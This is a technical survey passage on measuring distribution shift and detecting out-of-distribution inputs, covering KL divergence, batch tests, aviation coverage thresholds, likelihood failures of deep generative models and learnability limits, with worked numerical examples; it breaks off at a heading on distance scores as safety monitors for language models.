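Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, used the deployment-first direction to study models that predict the energies and forces of atoms in materials. They trained three kinds of network on subsets of a large pool, chosen by ten selection rules, and labelled each atomic structure by the chemical elements in it. They computed the divergence from test set to training subset, with smoothing so that a combination of elements missing from the subset would not make it infinite. To account for small subsets missing more combinations by chance, they subtracted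 the divergence expected from a random subset of the same size. Models trained on subsets with higher adjusted divergence tended to have higher loss relative to random selection, with rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.89 in all six pairings of network and test set.

Furthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the structure farthest from those already chosen, was one of the weaker rules. It keeps the directed Hausdorff distance from the pool to the training subset small, but it often did worse than random selection. A likely reason is that it fills much of the subset with unusual structures that are rare in the test set.

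### The link to Mahalanobis distance

For two Gaussians with the same covariance Σ, KL divergence reduces to a Mahalanobis distance. Let the training mean be μ₀, the deployment mean μ₁ and the shift δ = μ₁ − μ₀. Write a deployment input as *x* = μ₁ + *e*, where *e* is random variation that averages zero. The constants in the two densities cancel, which leaves

ln( P(*x*)/Q(*x*) ) = ½ (*e* + δ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*e* + δ) − ½ *e*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *e* = *e*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ + ½ δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

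The first term on the right averages zero, so

KL(P‖Q) = ½ δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

If the training and deployment data are Gaussian with the same covariance, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is half the squared Mahalanobis distance between their means, and it is the same in both directions. Shifting the mean by one standard deviation gives a divergence of 0.5 nats.

When the spreads differ, the divergence is no longer symmetric. If the means agree but deployment has twice the standard deviation of training, KL(P‖Q) is 0.81 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.32. The distance between the means is zero here, so it would not detect the change.

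### How quickly a batch reveals a shift

KL divergence also determines how fast evidence of a shift builds up. If an engineer knows both distributions exactly, the best possible test adds up ln(P(*x*)/Q(*x*)) over the batch and raises an alarm when the total is high. For a shifted batch of *n* independent inputs, the total averages *n* × KL(P‖Q), while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of *n*.

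If the mean of a unit Gaussian shifts by 0.2, the divergence is 0.02 nats. At a 1% false positive rate, the alarm threshold for a single input is 2.33, and a shifted input exceeds it about 1.7% of the time, compared with 1% for an unshifted one. Averaging 500 inputs divides the standard deviation by √500, so the shift equals 0.2 × √500 = 4.5 standard deviations of the average. The best test at the same false positive rate then detects about 98% of shifted batches, compared with 37% for batches of 100.

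Stein's lemma gives the general rule. If the false positive rate is held fixed, the best test's chance of missing a shifted batch shrinks roughly as

e^(−*n* × KL(Q‖P))

Here the training distribution comes first, the reverse of the order used to check coverage. The kangaroo example shows why. A detector that raises an alarm at the first kangaroo misses a shifted batch only if the batch contains none, which has probability 0.99ⁿ = e^(−0.01*n*). The 0.01 in the exponent is KL(Q‖P). The infinite KL(P‖Q) instead reflects that this detector never raises a false alarm.

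The lemma describes a rate for large batches and can be far off for any given batch size. For the shifted Gaussian with *n* = 500, the formula gives a miss rate of e^(−10), or 0.005%, but the true rate is 1.6%.

Total variation limits how well a detector can classify a single input. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. A detector flags some set of inputs, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most the total variation. For the Gaussian moved by 0.2, the total variation is 0.08, and even the best threshold flags only 54% of shifted inputs, along with 46% of ordinary ones.

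Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

For the shifted Gaussian the bound is √0.01 = 0.1, close to the true 0.08. KL divergences of independent inputs add up, so the bound for a batch of *n* is 0.1 × √*n*. With 25 inputs it is 0.5, which means that no detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch more than 51% of shifted batches. (The best one actually catches about 9%.)

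The inequality guarantees that when the KL divergence is small, it is hard to tell whether a single input came from training or deployment, but it doesn't guarantee that this is easy when the divergence is large. In the kangaroo example, KL(P‖Q) is infinite, but the total variation is only 0.01 because 99% of deployment frames look like training frames. Even when the divergence is small, the frequency of a rare kind of input can change by a large factor.

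### Estimating the divergence from samples

These calculations assume that P and Q are known. In practice the engineer has two sets of examples and must estimate the probabilities, or at least their ratio.

The simplest approach divides the range of a variable into bins and compares the share of inputs in each. Wide bins miss part of the shift. Splitting the unit Gaussian at zero, for example, captures only 0.013 of the 0.02 nats. With narrow bins, random differences in the counts push the estimate up. For *k* bins and *n* deployment inputs, the estimated KL(P‖Q) averages about (*k* − 1)/(2*n*) even if nothing has changed and the training shares are known exactly. A hundred bins and 500 inputs give about 0.1 nats, five times the 0.02 nats caused by the real shift of 0.2. The number of bins also grows exponentially with the number of variables, like the number of cells needed to cover a ten-dimensional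 cube.

A second approach estimates the ratio P/Q directly by training a classifier to distinguish deployment inputs from training inputs. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and assigns an input a probability *c* of coming from deployment, then *c*/(1 − *c*) estimates the ratio for that input. An input with *c* = 0.8 has an estimated ratio of 4 and a log-ratio of 1.39. The average log-ratio over deployment inputs that the classifier was not trained on estimates KL(P‖Q). Using inputs it was trained on can produce a large estimate even when there is no divergence, because the classifier can memorise them.

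Nearest neighbours offer a third approach, based on the density estimate from the *k*-th-neighbour distance. For a deployment input, let ρ be the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the other *n* − 1 deployment inputs, and ν the distance to its *k*-th nearest among *m* training examples. Dividing one density estimate by the other gives

ln( P(*x*)/Q(*x*) ) ≈ *d* ln(ν/ρ) + ln( *m*/(*n* − 1) )

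which the engineer again averages over the deployment inputs. There are no bins to choose, but the formula multiplies errors by the number of dimensions *d*. With 768 features, a 1% error in ν/ρ changes the result by about 7.6 nats.

Computing the divergence from fewer features reduces this problem but can hide the shift. Passing both populations through the same network can lower but never raise the KL divergence between them.

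### What a sample can certify

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on every method that computes a high-confidence lower bound on KL(P‖Q) from N samples of Q, even when P is known exactly. If the method must work for every possible pair of distributions, its bound will almost always be below ln N. For example, if the bound may exceed the true divergence 1% of the time, it will be below ln N at least 96% of the time.

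The proof replaces Q with a mixture:

Q̃ = (1 − 1/N) Q + (1/N) P

The mixture gives every outcome at least 1/N of its probability under P, so KL(P‖Q̃) is at most ln N. But N draws from Q̃ have at least a one-in-four chance of including nothing from the P part, in which case they are indistinguishable from N draws from Q. A method that often gave values above ln N on samples from Q would therefore also give them too often on samples from Q̃, where they would be wrong because the true divergence is at most ln N.

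If P is the deployment distribution and Q the training distribution, then N is the number of training examples, and a million examples can certify a divergence of at most 13.8 nats. Divergences in feature space can be far larger. If each of 768 independent features shifts by one standard deviation, the divergence is 384 nats, and certifying it would take about 10¹⁶⁷ examples. Almost any test would still detect this shift immediately, because the theorem limits only the size of the divergence that samples can certify.

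The theorem does not rule out larger values under extra assumptions. If the distributions are assumed to be Gaussian, a modest sample is enough to estimate 384 nats, but the assumption may be wrong. The theorem also does not cover the case where Q is known exactly and only P is sampled. For example, if 100 out of 100 deployment inputs fall in a region, chosen in advance, to which Q gives a probability of e^(−100), we can certify more than 90 nats with 99% confidence, although ln 100 is only 4.6. In most applications, however, both distributions are known only through samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states that, with *n* samples from each, the certified value stays below ln *n*.

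### Alternatives to KL divergence

Other measures of the difference between distributions each repair a particular fault of KL divergence. Jensen-Shannon divergence removes the infinities. It compares P and Q with their average M = ½(P + Q):

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

M gives some probability to everything that P or Q can produce, so no term divides by zero. The result is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. Any two distributions that don't overlap reach this maximum, however close or far apart they are.

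Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart values are. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The table compares the measures on four changes.

| Change from training to deployment | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A unit Gaussian moves by 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.2 |
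| Every value moves from 0 to 0.01 | Infinite | Infinite | 1 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Every value moves from 0 to 100 | Infinite | Infinite | 1 | 0.69 | 100 |
| 1% of values move from 0 to 50 | Infinite | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.5 |

Only Wasserstein distance separates the second row from the third, but it requires a meaningful distance between two inputs, and defining one for images is the original problem. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, points out that if an attacker changes every image by less than ε, the Wasserstein distance between the original and altered distributions is also below ε. Such small changes can still make a classifier fail.

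With many dimensions, Wasserstein distance takes many samples to estimate, so engineers often project the data onto single directions and measure the distance along each. The maximum-sliced distance is the largest of these distances. In the simplest case in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (Maillard and Goldt, 2026), the data are Gaussian with one dominant direction among a very large number, and a model learns the distribution from examples. KL divergence adds up the errors over all directions, so to leading order it is the same whether or not the model has learned the dominant one, while the maximum-sliced distance differs between the two cases.

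Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids estimating densities. It uses a kernel κ(*a*, *b*), a similarity score that is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = average κ within training + average κ within deployment − 2 × average κ across the two

With κ(*a*, *b*) = e^(−(*a*−*b*)²/4), training inputs 0 and 1, and deployment inputs 2 and 3, the similarity is 0.78 within each set and averages 0.40 between the sets, so MMD² is about 0.75. To judge whether a value is unusually high, the engineer shuffles the training and deployment labels many times and recomputes MMD each time. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD at least as high as the original. The main difficulty is choosing how quickly similarity falls with distance, because a kernel that is too narrow or too wide treats all pairs of inputs almost alike.

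### Testing batches in practice

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran an influential early comparison of batch tests. They altered test images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating images or removing most of a class. Each method reduced each image to a short list of numbers, then tested whether the altered images differed from ordinary ones at the 5% significance level.

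The best method used the class probabilities from an ordinary trained classifier. It compared the probabilities for each class using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and corrected for the number of tests. It detected 19% of the shifts from 10 images, 47% from 100, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. A classifier trained to separate the two sets needed more data, detecting 1% of shifts from 10 images and 67% from 10,000. Shifts that altered only some of the images were much harder to detect. From 100 images, the best method detected 64% of shifts that altered every image and 25% of those that altered one in ten.

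More recent results also favor larger batches. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and ran them on others. On one new collection, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 98% to 84%. Six detectors that score one image at a time had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77, with Mahalanobis distance the highest. Tests on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images generally detected the shift more often as the window grew, although one test worked well even with 16. A drone has to wait for the window to fill, which may take too long for it to avoid a collision.

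Their detection rate is the share of shifted windows that a test flags, so a test that flagged everything would score 100%. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) compared batch tests on a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. They added artificial labels and, partway through, changed how the labels depended on the other columns. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on each column flagged every batch, shifted or not, because columns that resembled identifiers always differed from the reference rows. When the change flipped 5 to 10% of the labels, MMD caught 80% of the shifted batches at a false positive rate of 3.2%. That false positive rate is slightly optimistic, because they had also used some of the same unshifted batches to set the threshold. When the change flipped fewer than 0.6% of the labels, no test was reliable, even with about 2.75 million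 rows per batch.

Pullu and colleagues also tested KL divergence one column at a time, a common shortcut that avoids having too many bins. It fails when the columns keep their individual distributions and only the relationship between them changes. Suppose two columns contain zeros and ones in equal numbers, and they always agree in training and always disagree in deployment. The KL divergence of each column is zero, while the KL divergence of the pair is infinite. The study used five families of artificial data streams, all with changes of this general kind. The column-by-column KL test missed the shift in four families and detected it in the fifth only because of a quirk in how the data had been generated. MMD on the combined columns detected the shift in all five.

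Batch tests are still uncommon in some fields that would benefit from them. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a surveillance plan. They recommend one test for a change in the data and another for a drop in accuracy beyond an agreed margin. The second test needs correct diagnoses for new patients, which are slow and expensive to obtain.

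The separate accuracy test is important because a batch test with enough data will also detect trivial changes. Rabanser and colleagues found that the official training and test sets of MNIST differ significantly, partly because of how people drew the digit 6. The difference did not harm the classifier.

### Coverage thresholds in aviation

In aviation, engineers have used KL divergence to judge how large a mismatch is when a significance test is too sensitive. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers of AI systems to show that their data represent the conditions in which the system will operate, but it sets no numerical limits. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure and tries it on simulated encounters between aircraft. For each input variable,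 such as relative altitude, the developer specifies a target distribution, sorts the data into bins and computes KL(target‖data). Because the target comes first, the divergence increases when the data lack conditions that the target includes.

They first tried a chi-squared test, but with 1.97 million rows it rejected even a variable that matched its target almost perfectly. They therefore adopted bands for the size of the divergence. These bands are their own engineering guidance and have no regulatory force. The last column shows how many standard deviations a Gaussian would have to shift to produce the same divergence.

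| KL(target‖data), in nats | Rating | Equivalent Gaussian shift |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Excellent | Below 0.32 |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Good | 0.32 to 0.55 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | Moderate | 0.55 to 0.77 |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | Poor | 0.77 to 1 |
| 0.50 and above | Fail | 1 and above |

In one of the two simulated systems, the Kullback-Leibler divergence was 0.0002 for time to closest approach and 1.04 for relative altitude. The altitude data spanned 93% of the permitted range, so a simple range check would have missed the mismatch. Most encounters were within 500 feet of level, while the target distribution spread them much more widely. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that the target may be wrong, because it came from expert judgement and realistic encounters cluster near level flight.

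The rating also depends on the probability assigned to empty bins, which is arbitrary. The procedure uses one in a million to avoid infinities. Suppose the target is uniform over 100 bins, and the data leave seven empty and are spread evenly across the rest. The divergence is then 0.58, which is a fail, but assigning one in ten thousand instead would give 0.26, a moderate rating. Stefani and colleagues reduce this problem by requiring at least one example in every bin before the divergence counts as evidence.

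As a cross-check they computed Cramér's V, a version of the chi-squared statistic that does not grow with the amount of data, and its value for relative altitude counted as good. This is weak reassurance, because the published values of V and KL divergence do not agree. When data are close to the target, KL divergence should be about V²/2. For the range to the other aircraft, V is 0.021, which implies a divergence of about 0.0002 nats, but the reported divergence is 0.024. At least one of the measures was probably not computed by the stated formula.

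The procedure tests each variable separately, so, like column-by-column KL monitoring, it cannot detect missing combinations of values. The altitudes and closing times could each match their targets while the data contained no encounter that was both close to level and seconds from collision. Stefani and colleagues use a separate check on pairs of variables to cover such combinations.

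## Scoring a single input by its likelihood

KL divergence compares two distributions, so it cannot score a single input, such as a camera frame or an X-ray. But it is an average of log-ratios, and each input has its own log-ratio. Computing that log-ratio requires the densities of both the training distribution and the novel inputs, and an engineer normally has examples only from the training distribution. The usual substitute omits the density of the novel inputs and scores each input by its likelihood, the density that a model fitted to the training data gives it.

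### Maximum likelihood minimises KL divergence

A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs themselves, and many such models provide a density p_θ(*x*), where θ stands for the adjustable parameters. Engineers usually fit θ by maximum likelihood, which makes the average of ln p_θ(*x*) over the training examples as high as possible. If *p* is the true training density, splitting the log-ratio in the definition of KL divergence gives

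KL(*p*‖p_θ) = average of −ln p_θ(*x*) − H(*p*)

The average is over training inputs. H(*p*) is the entropy, the average surprise that remains even with a perfect model. It doesn't depend on θ, so raising the likelihood lowers the divergence from the data to the model by the same amount.

The natural OOD score for a single input is its surprise, −ln p_θ(*x*). If the model is a single Gaussian, this is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. A deep generative model can fit far more complicated shapes than an ellipse, so researchers expected it to detect OOD inputs better.

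### Higher likelihood for the wrong images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this expectation in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) using Glow, a model that turns images into simple noise through invertible steps and can therefore compute densities exactly. The table gives the average surprise in bits per dimension, −log₂ p_θ(*x*) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

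| Training images | New images from the same collection | Images from another collection |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, photographs of animals and vehicles | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST, pictures of clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.07 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model assigns a typical image of a house number roughly 2^3,300 times the density of a typical photograph of the kind it trained on, so a detector that flags low likelihoods would do worse than guessing.

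Nalisnick and colleagues also found the problem in two other families of generative model, and averaging five separately trained Glows made no difference. It was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have avoided it. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to photographs than to house numbers.

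### Explanations for the failure

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the result to variance. House numbers and photographs have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around them. The same thing happens with a perfect model of Gaussian data. Suppose each of 3,072 training variables has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the novel inputs have the same mean but half the standard deviation. The surprise per variable is *x*²/2 plus a constant, and the *x*²/2 term averages 0.5 for training inputs and 0.125 for novel ones. Over all the variables, a novel input is on average 1,152 nats less surprising than a training input.

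Approximating the log density with a quadratic gives a similar formula for a simplified version of Glow. The formula predicts that images of house numbers get higher likelihoods than photographs, whatever the model's parameters are. The approximation is crude, but a direct check agreed with it. Moving the pixels of either collection towards mid-grey, which shrinks their variance, raised the images' likelihood.

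Caterini et al. (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the effect through entropy. If the novel inputs have density *q*, their average surprise is

KL(*q*‖p_θ) + H(*q*)

The divergence term rises with novelty, as novelty detection requires, but the entropy term falls when the novel inputs are simple. In the Gaussian example, halving the standard deviation adds 0.318 nats of divergence per variable and removes 0.693 nats of entropy, so the novel inputs are 0.375 nats less surprising.

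Those novel inputs are still easy to recognise by their squared distance from the mean, which averages 768, while that of the training inputs averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of 78. The density is high that close to the mean, but training inputs practically never fall there. Information theorists call the region where samples do fall the typical set. It consists of the inputs whose surprise is close to the entropy. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) observe in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* that a model's typical set and its region of highest density need not coincide.

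If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. It is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. But there are about 2.4 × 10²³ sequences with 75 heads and only one with 100, so the all-heads sequence almost never occurs. On this account, an image of a house number can likewise have a high likelihood under a model trained on CIFAR-10 and still be very unlikely to appear among samples from that model.

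Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) reject that account in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They argue that even an infinite supply of CIFAR-10 images would contain no house numbers, so the true density of house numbers is zero and the model's estimate is wrong. A tiny error can be enough to rank novel images above training images. Suppose the training distribution spreads its probability evenly over a million images, and a model moves 1% of that probability to 10,000 novel ones. Each novel image then has probability 0.000001, slightly above the 0.00000099 left for each training image. The divergence from data to model is only 0.01 nats because, as in the kangaroo example, it averages over training images alone. With 100 novel images instead of 10,000, moving 0.01% is enough.

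The model's design probably contributes to the error. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Robin Schirrmeister and others that replacing Glow's convolutional layers, which process small patches of an image, improved detection on these pairs of collections but worsened the likelihoods. Zhang and colleagues also trained another generative model explicitly to lower the density of OOD images, and its likelihoods on ordinary images could stay high. Models that do both therefore exist, but ordinary maximum-likelihood training does not produce them.

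They concede that nobody can test whether the two collections are disjoint. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the photographs gives every image a nonzero density. This objection is weak on its own, because slight noise would give a house number only a tiny density. Le Lan and Dinh's main argument applies even when the model is perfect.

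### Densities depend on the coordinates

Density is probability per unit of space, so it depends on how the inputs are measured. Suppose a training set consists of cubes with edges between 1 and 3 centimetres, and the density at edge length *s* is *s*/4. An engineer could describe the same cubes by face area or volume.

| Description of the cube | Density at edge 1 | Density at edge 3 | Cube that looks more novel |
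|---|---|---|---|
| Edge length | 0.25 | 0.75 | The small one |
| Area of a face | 0.125 | 0.125 | Neither |
| Volume | 0.083 | 0.028 | The large one |

The cubes and their probabilities are the same in every row. The general rule for an invertible change of description *z* = *f*(*x*) is

density of *z* = *p*(*x*) / |*f*′(*x*)|

With many variables, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces *f*′. The density falls where *f* stretches the space and rises where *f* squeezes it.

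Le Lan and Dinh prove that if the density is positive everywhere on a convex region, then for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, an invertible change of coordinates can make the density equal to that score, so the inputs can be ranked in any order. With two or more variables, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of an ordinary input and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was. Knowing that the features follow a standard Gaussian therefore does not make the ranking reliable. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives an example from physics, where the task is to find a rare signal among background events. A change of variables aligns the background with the signal, and selecting low-density events no longer finds the signal.

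The standard coordinates are also arbitrary, even though nobody chose them to make a detector fail. Le Lan and Dinh generated an image in which nearly all pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A viewer would pick out the white pixels, but a density threshold flags only the dark grey ones. This is because the black pixels are spread over a thousand times as much colour space as the white ones, so black and white have the same density.

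The log-ratio inside KL divergence does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels. The likelihood score uses only one of the two densities, so the factor remains. Relabelling discrete inputs such as text does not change their probabilities, but these probabilities depend on similar choices, such as how to split the text into tokens.

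Zhang and colleagues respond that an input outside the support stays outside it in any coordinates. Re-ranking is then harmless if novel inputs never overlap with training ones and the model has learned the support correctly. The house-number example suggests that models trained with current methods do not learn the support correctly.

### Why a worse model can be a better detector

Li and colleagues, who found that a classifier's features can fail to separate dogs from cats, make a related argument about generative models with a one-variable example. Training inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and novel inputs come from N(2,1).

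With the true training density, the score is *x*²/2 plus a constant, so it rises with distance from 0. The AUROC is the chance that a novel input *y* is farther from 0 than an ordinary input *x*, which happens exactly when *y* − *x* and *y* + *x* have the same sign. These are independent Gaussians with mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so each is positive with probability 0.921. The AUROC is therefore 0.921² + 0.079² = 0.855.

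The likelihood ratio does better. Dividing the novel density by the training density gives

*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*) = e^(2*x* − 2)

which rises steadily with *x*. The AUROC is now the chance that *y* is greater than *x*, or 0.921. The true density loses accuracy by flagging inputs far to the left, where there is nothing novel to find.

A badly wrong model can correct this by accident. If its mean is far to the left of all the data, distance from that mean ranks inputs in almost the same order as *x* itself.

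| Mean of the model | KL from training data to model, in nats | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 0 (the true mean) | 0 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 |
| −5 | 12.5 | 0.921 |

The models with means of 1 and −1 fit the training data equally badly, but the first is useless as a detector and the second is nearly ideal, so fit alone is a poor guide to detection. The left-hand model isn't better in general. If the novel inputs came from N(−2,1), the true density would still score 0.855, while the model at −5 would drop to 0.079.

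Zhang and colleagues produced the same effect with images. They treated a pretrained Glow model as the true distribution, so that the true density was known exactly, and briefly trained a second Glow on 40,000 images generated by the first. The second model fit worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but it was better at separating photographs of celebrities from the generated images, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96 for the true density.

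Real models behave similarly. The Mahalanobis detector is itself a generative model, a mixture of one Gaussian per class. When Li and colleagues moved its covariance towards the identity matrix, the model fit the data worse but detected OOD inputs better. They also trained RealNVP models (relatives of Glow) of several sizes on faces, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The models with the lowest likelihoods detected poorly, but beyond a certain point, higher likelihood lowered the AUROC.

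More capable image generators have not removed the problem. Li and colleagues tested an ImageNet-trained diffusion transformer, a model that generates images by removing noise step by step. They scored each image by the model's denoising error, which approximates a bound on the image's likelihood. The score worked reasonably well on iNaturalist's wildlife photographs but failed completely on photographs of textures. The model could often reconstruct a noisy texture accurately even though it had never trained on that collection, so its error stayed low. Likelihood scores can still be useful when the novelty is in fine detail, which may be why a generative model detected the altered brain recordings that Bomatter and Gouk's classifiers missed.

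If training inputs have density *p* and novel inputs have density *q*, then by the Neyman-Pearson lemma, thresholding *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) catches the most novel inputs at any given false positive rate. When *q* is constant, this is equivalent to thresholding *p*(*x*). A likelihood score is therefore the best possible test for novel inputs spread evenly over the input space, but whether they are spread evenly depends on the coordinates used.

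The level of detail matters in the same way. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with a thousand breeds of dog and ten of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed. A model that learns the breeds correctly will then score every dog as more novel than every cat, which doesn't help someone looking for animals that are neither.

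### Limits that apply to every score

Zhang and colleagues prove that any score φ(*x*) computed from a single input fails to detect some novel inputs, even if it is based on perfect knowledge of the training distribution. The proof assumes that, for some range of scores that occurs with positive probability, knowing the score still leaves some uncertainty about which input produced it. Under this assumption, there is another distribution whose scores are distributed exactly like those of the training inputs. At every threshold, the detector therefore flags inputs from that distribution only as often as it raises false alarms.

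Their illustration uses a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud in which a point's density depends only on its distance from the centre. Rotating each point around the centre until it lies on one diagonal line therefore changes neither the likelihoods nor the Mahalanobis distances, even though the difference is obvious in a plot.

The theorem proves that such a distribution exists, but not that a deployed system will encounter it. It also doesn't rule out detecting that distribution with a different score. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* extends the proof to two different novel distributions that share the same scores, so a single number cannot always distinguish one kind of novelty from another.

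Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask whether more training data would eventually produce a good detector. They fix a class of possible detectors and a set of possible situations, each with a training distribution, a novel distribution and a share of novel inputs. Detection is learnable if one algorithm, which sees only training examples, approaches the lowest error available in the class at a guaranteed rate in every situation. They prove several impossibility results:

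- If the set includes every possible situation, detection is not learnable for any class whose detectors differ at all in what they flag.
- Detection is also not learnable if the training and novel distributions overlap in some situation, the share of novel inputs there can take any value below 1, and the class can get the error on either group alone down to zero.
- Even if the distributions never overlap, detection is not learnable when three conditions hold together: some detector in the class flags each input, there is no limit on how many inputs a detector can accept, and the class has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility.

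The result for overlapping distributions holds because the best detector depends on how common novel inputs are. It accepts the region of overlap when they are rare and flags it when they are common. The training examples are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can determine which detector to choose. AUROC does not depend on the share of novel inputs, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove impossibility results for it as well in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

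They also prove that, for detectors built from fully connected networks and distributions that never overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256^3,072 possible images with 3,072 values, so the result has little practical value.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, identify more useful conditions. They allow any detector and distinguish two standards. The weaker standard lets the number of examples needed depend on the distributions, while the stronger requires a single number that is enough for all of them.

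| What the engineer can assume | Learnable, weaker standard | Learnable, stronger standard |
|---|---|---|
| Training and novel inputs never overlap | No | No |
| A gap of more than τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the training support has a bounded width |
| They never overlap, and one of the two always has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, with the same bound |
| They never overlap, and the training support is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
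| The same, and the training distribution has a density | Yes | No |

Without further assumptions, novel inputs could occupy the spaces between the training examples, however many examples there are. Assuming a gap of τ between novel inputs and the support of the training distribution rules this out. Garov and Chaudhuri's detector then amounts to accepting every input within τ of a training example, which is Devroye and Wise's union of balls. It never misses a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the support. In many dimensions, filling the support can take billions of examples, and the engineer still has to know τ.

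### What the repairs assume

Most repairs to the likelihood score bring back the missing density. They compare the model with a second, background model:

score(*x*) = ln p_background(*x*) − ln p_θ(*x*)

The ratio no longer depends on the coordinates. The background model is a guess about what novel inputs look like, and Zhang and colleagues describe three versions. Jie Ren and others (2019) trained it on perturbed copies of the training inputs, which works if novel inputs resemble those copies. Choi, Yoon and colleagues found in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) that methods trained on perturbed inputs fail on certain out-of-distribution datasets. Schirrmeister and others used a background model trained on a very large, varied collection of images, which suits novel inputs that are everyday images.

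Joan Serrà and others corrected for complexity with an ordinary image compressor. A compressor that stores an image in L(*x*) bits implicitly gives it a probability of 2^(−L(*x*)), so the score becomes

score(*x*) = −log₂ p_θ(*x*) − L(*x*)

Suppose the compressor needs 3 bits per value for house numbers and 5 for photographs. Subtracting these from Glow's figures of 2.39 and 3.46 gives scores per value of −0.61 and −1.54, so the house numbers now correctly score as more novel. The correction assumes that novel inputs are distributed as the compressor's file sizes imply. It can fail when the generative model has learned patterns that also describe unfamiliar images well, as the diffusion transformer apparently had for textures.

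Typicality tests use a single model and flag an input whose surprise is too far from the training average in either direction. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) reports that this works on many of the dataset pairs where plain likelihood failed, although results for the same pair varied drastically between generative models. The test assumes that novel inputs have unusual likelihoods, so it misses the Gaussian points rotated onto a diagonal, whose likelihoods are ordinary. A Glow trained on ImageNet also gave CIFAR-10 images only modestly higher likelihoods than ImageNet test images, so a typicality test has little to detect.

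Whether an input counts as typical depends on which of its properties is measured, and that choice is partly arbitrary. An input exactly at the mean of a high-dimensional Gaussian is highly atypical in its distance from the mean. But Li and colleagues note that the average of an ordinary input's variables is almost always close to zero, and by that measure the same input is typical. Zhang and colleagues think typicality tests work because they compensate for a known error in models, which assign too much likelihood to some novel images. If so, the tests might be less useful with a better-trained model.

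The most direct fix is to collect examples of novel inputs and train a classifier to recognise them, which estimates the ratio itself. Li and colleagues trained a network to accept keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as novel but could not reliably recognise hamsters and mice as novel, because they are closer to the accepted classes.

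## Distance scores as safety monitors for language models

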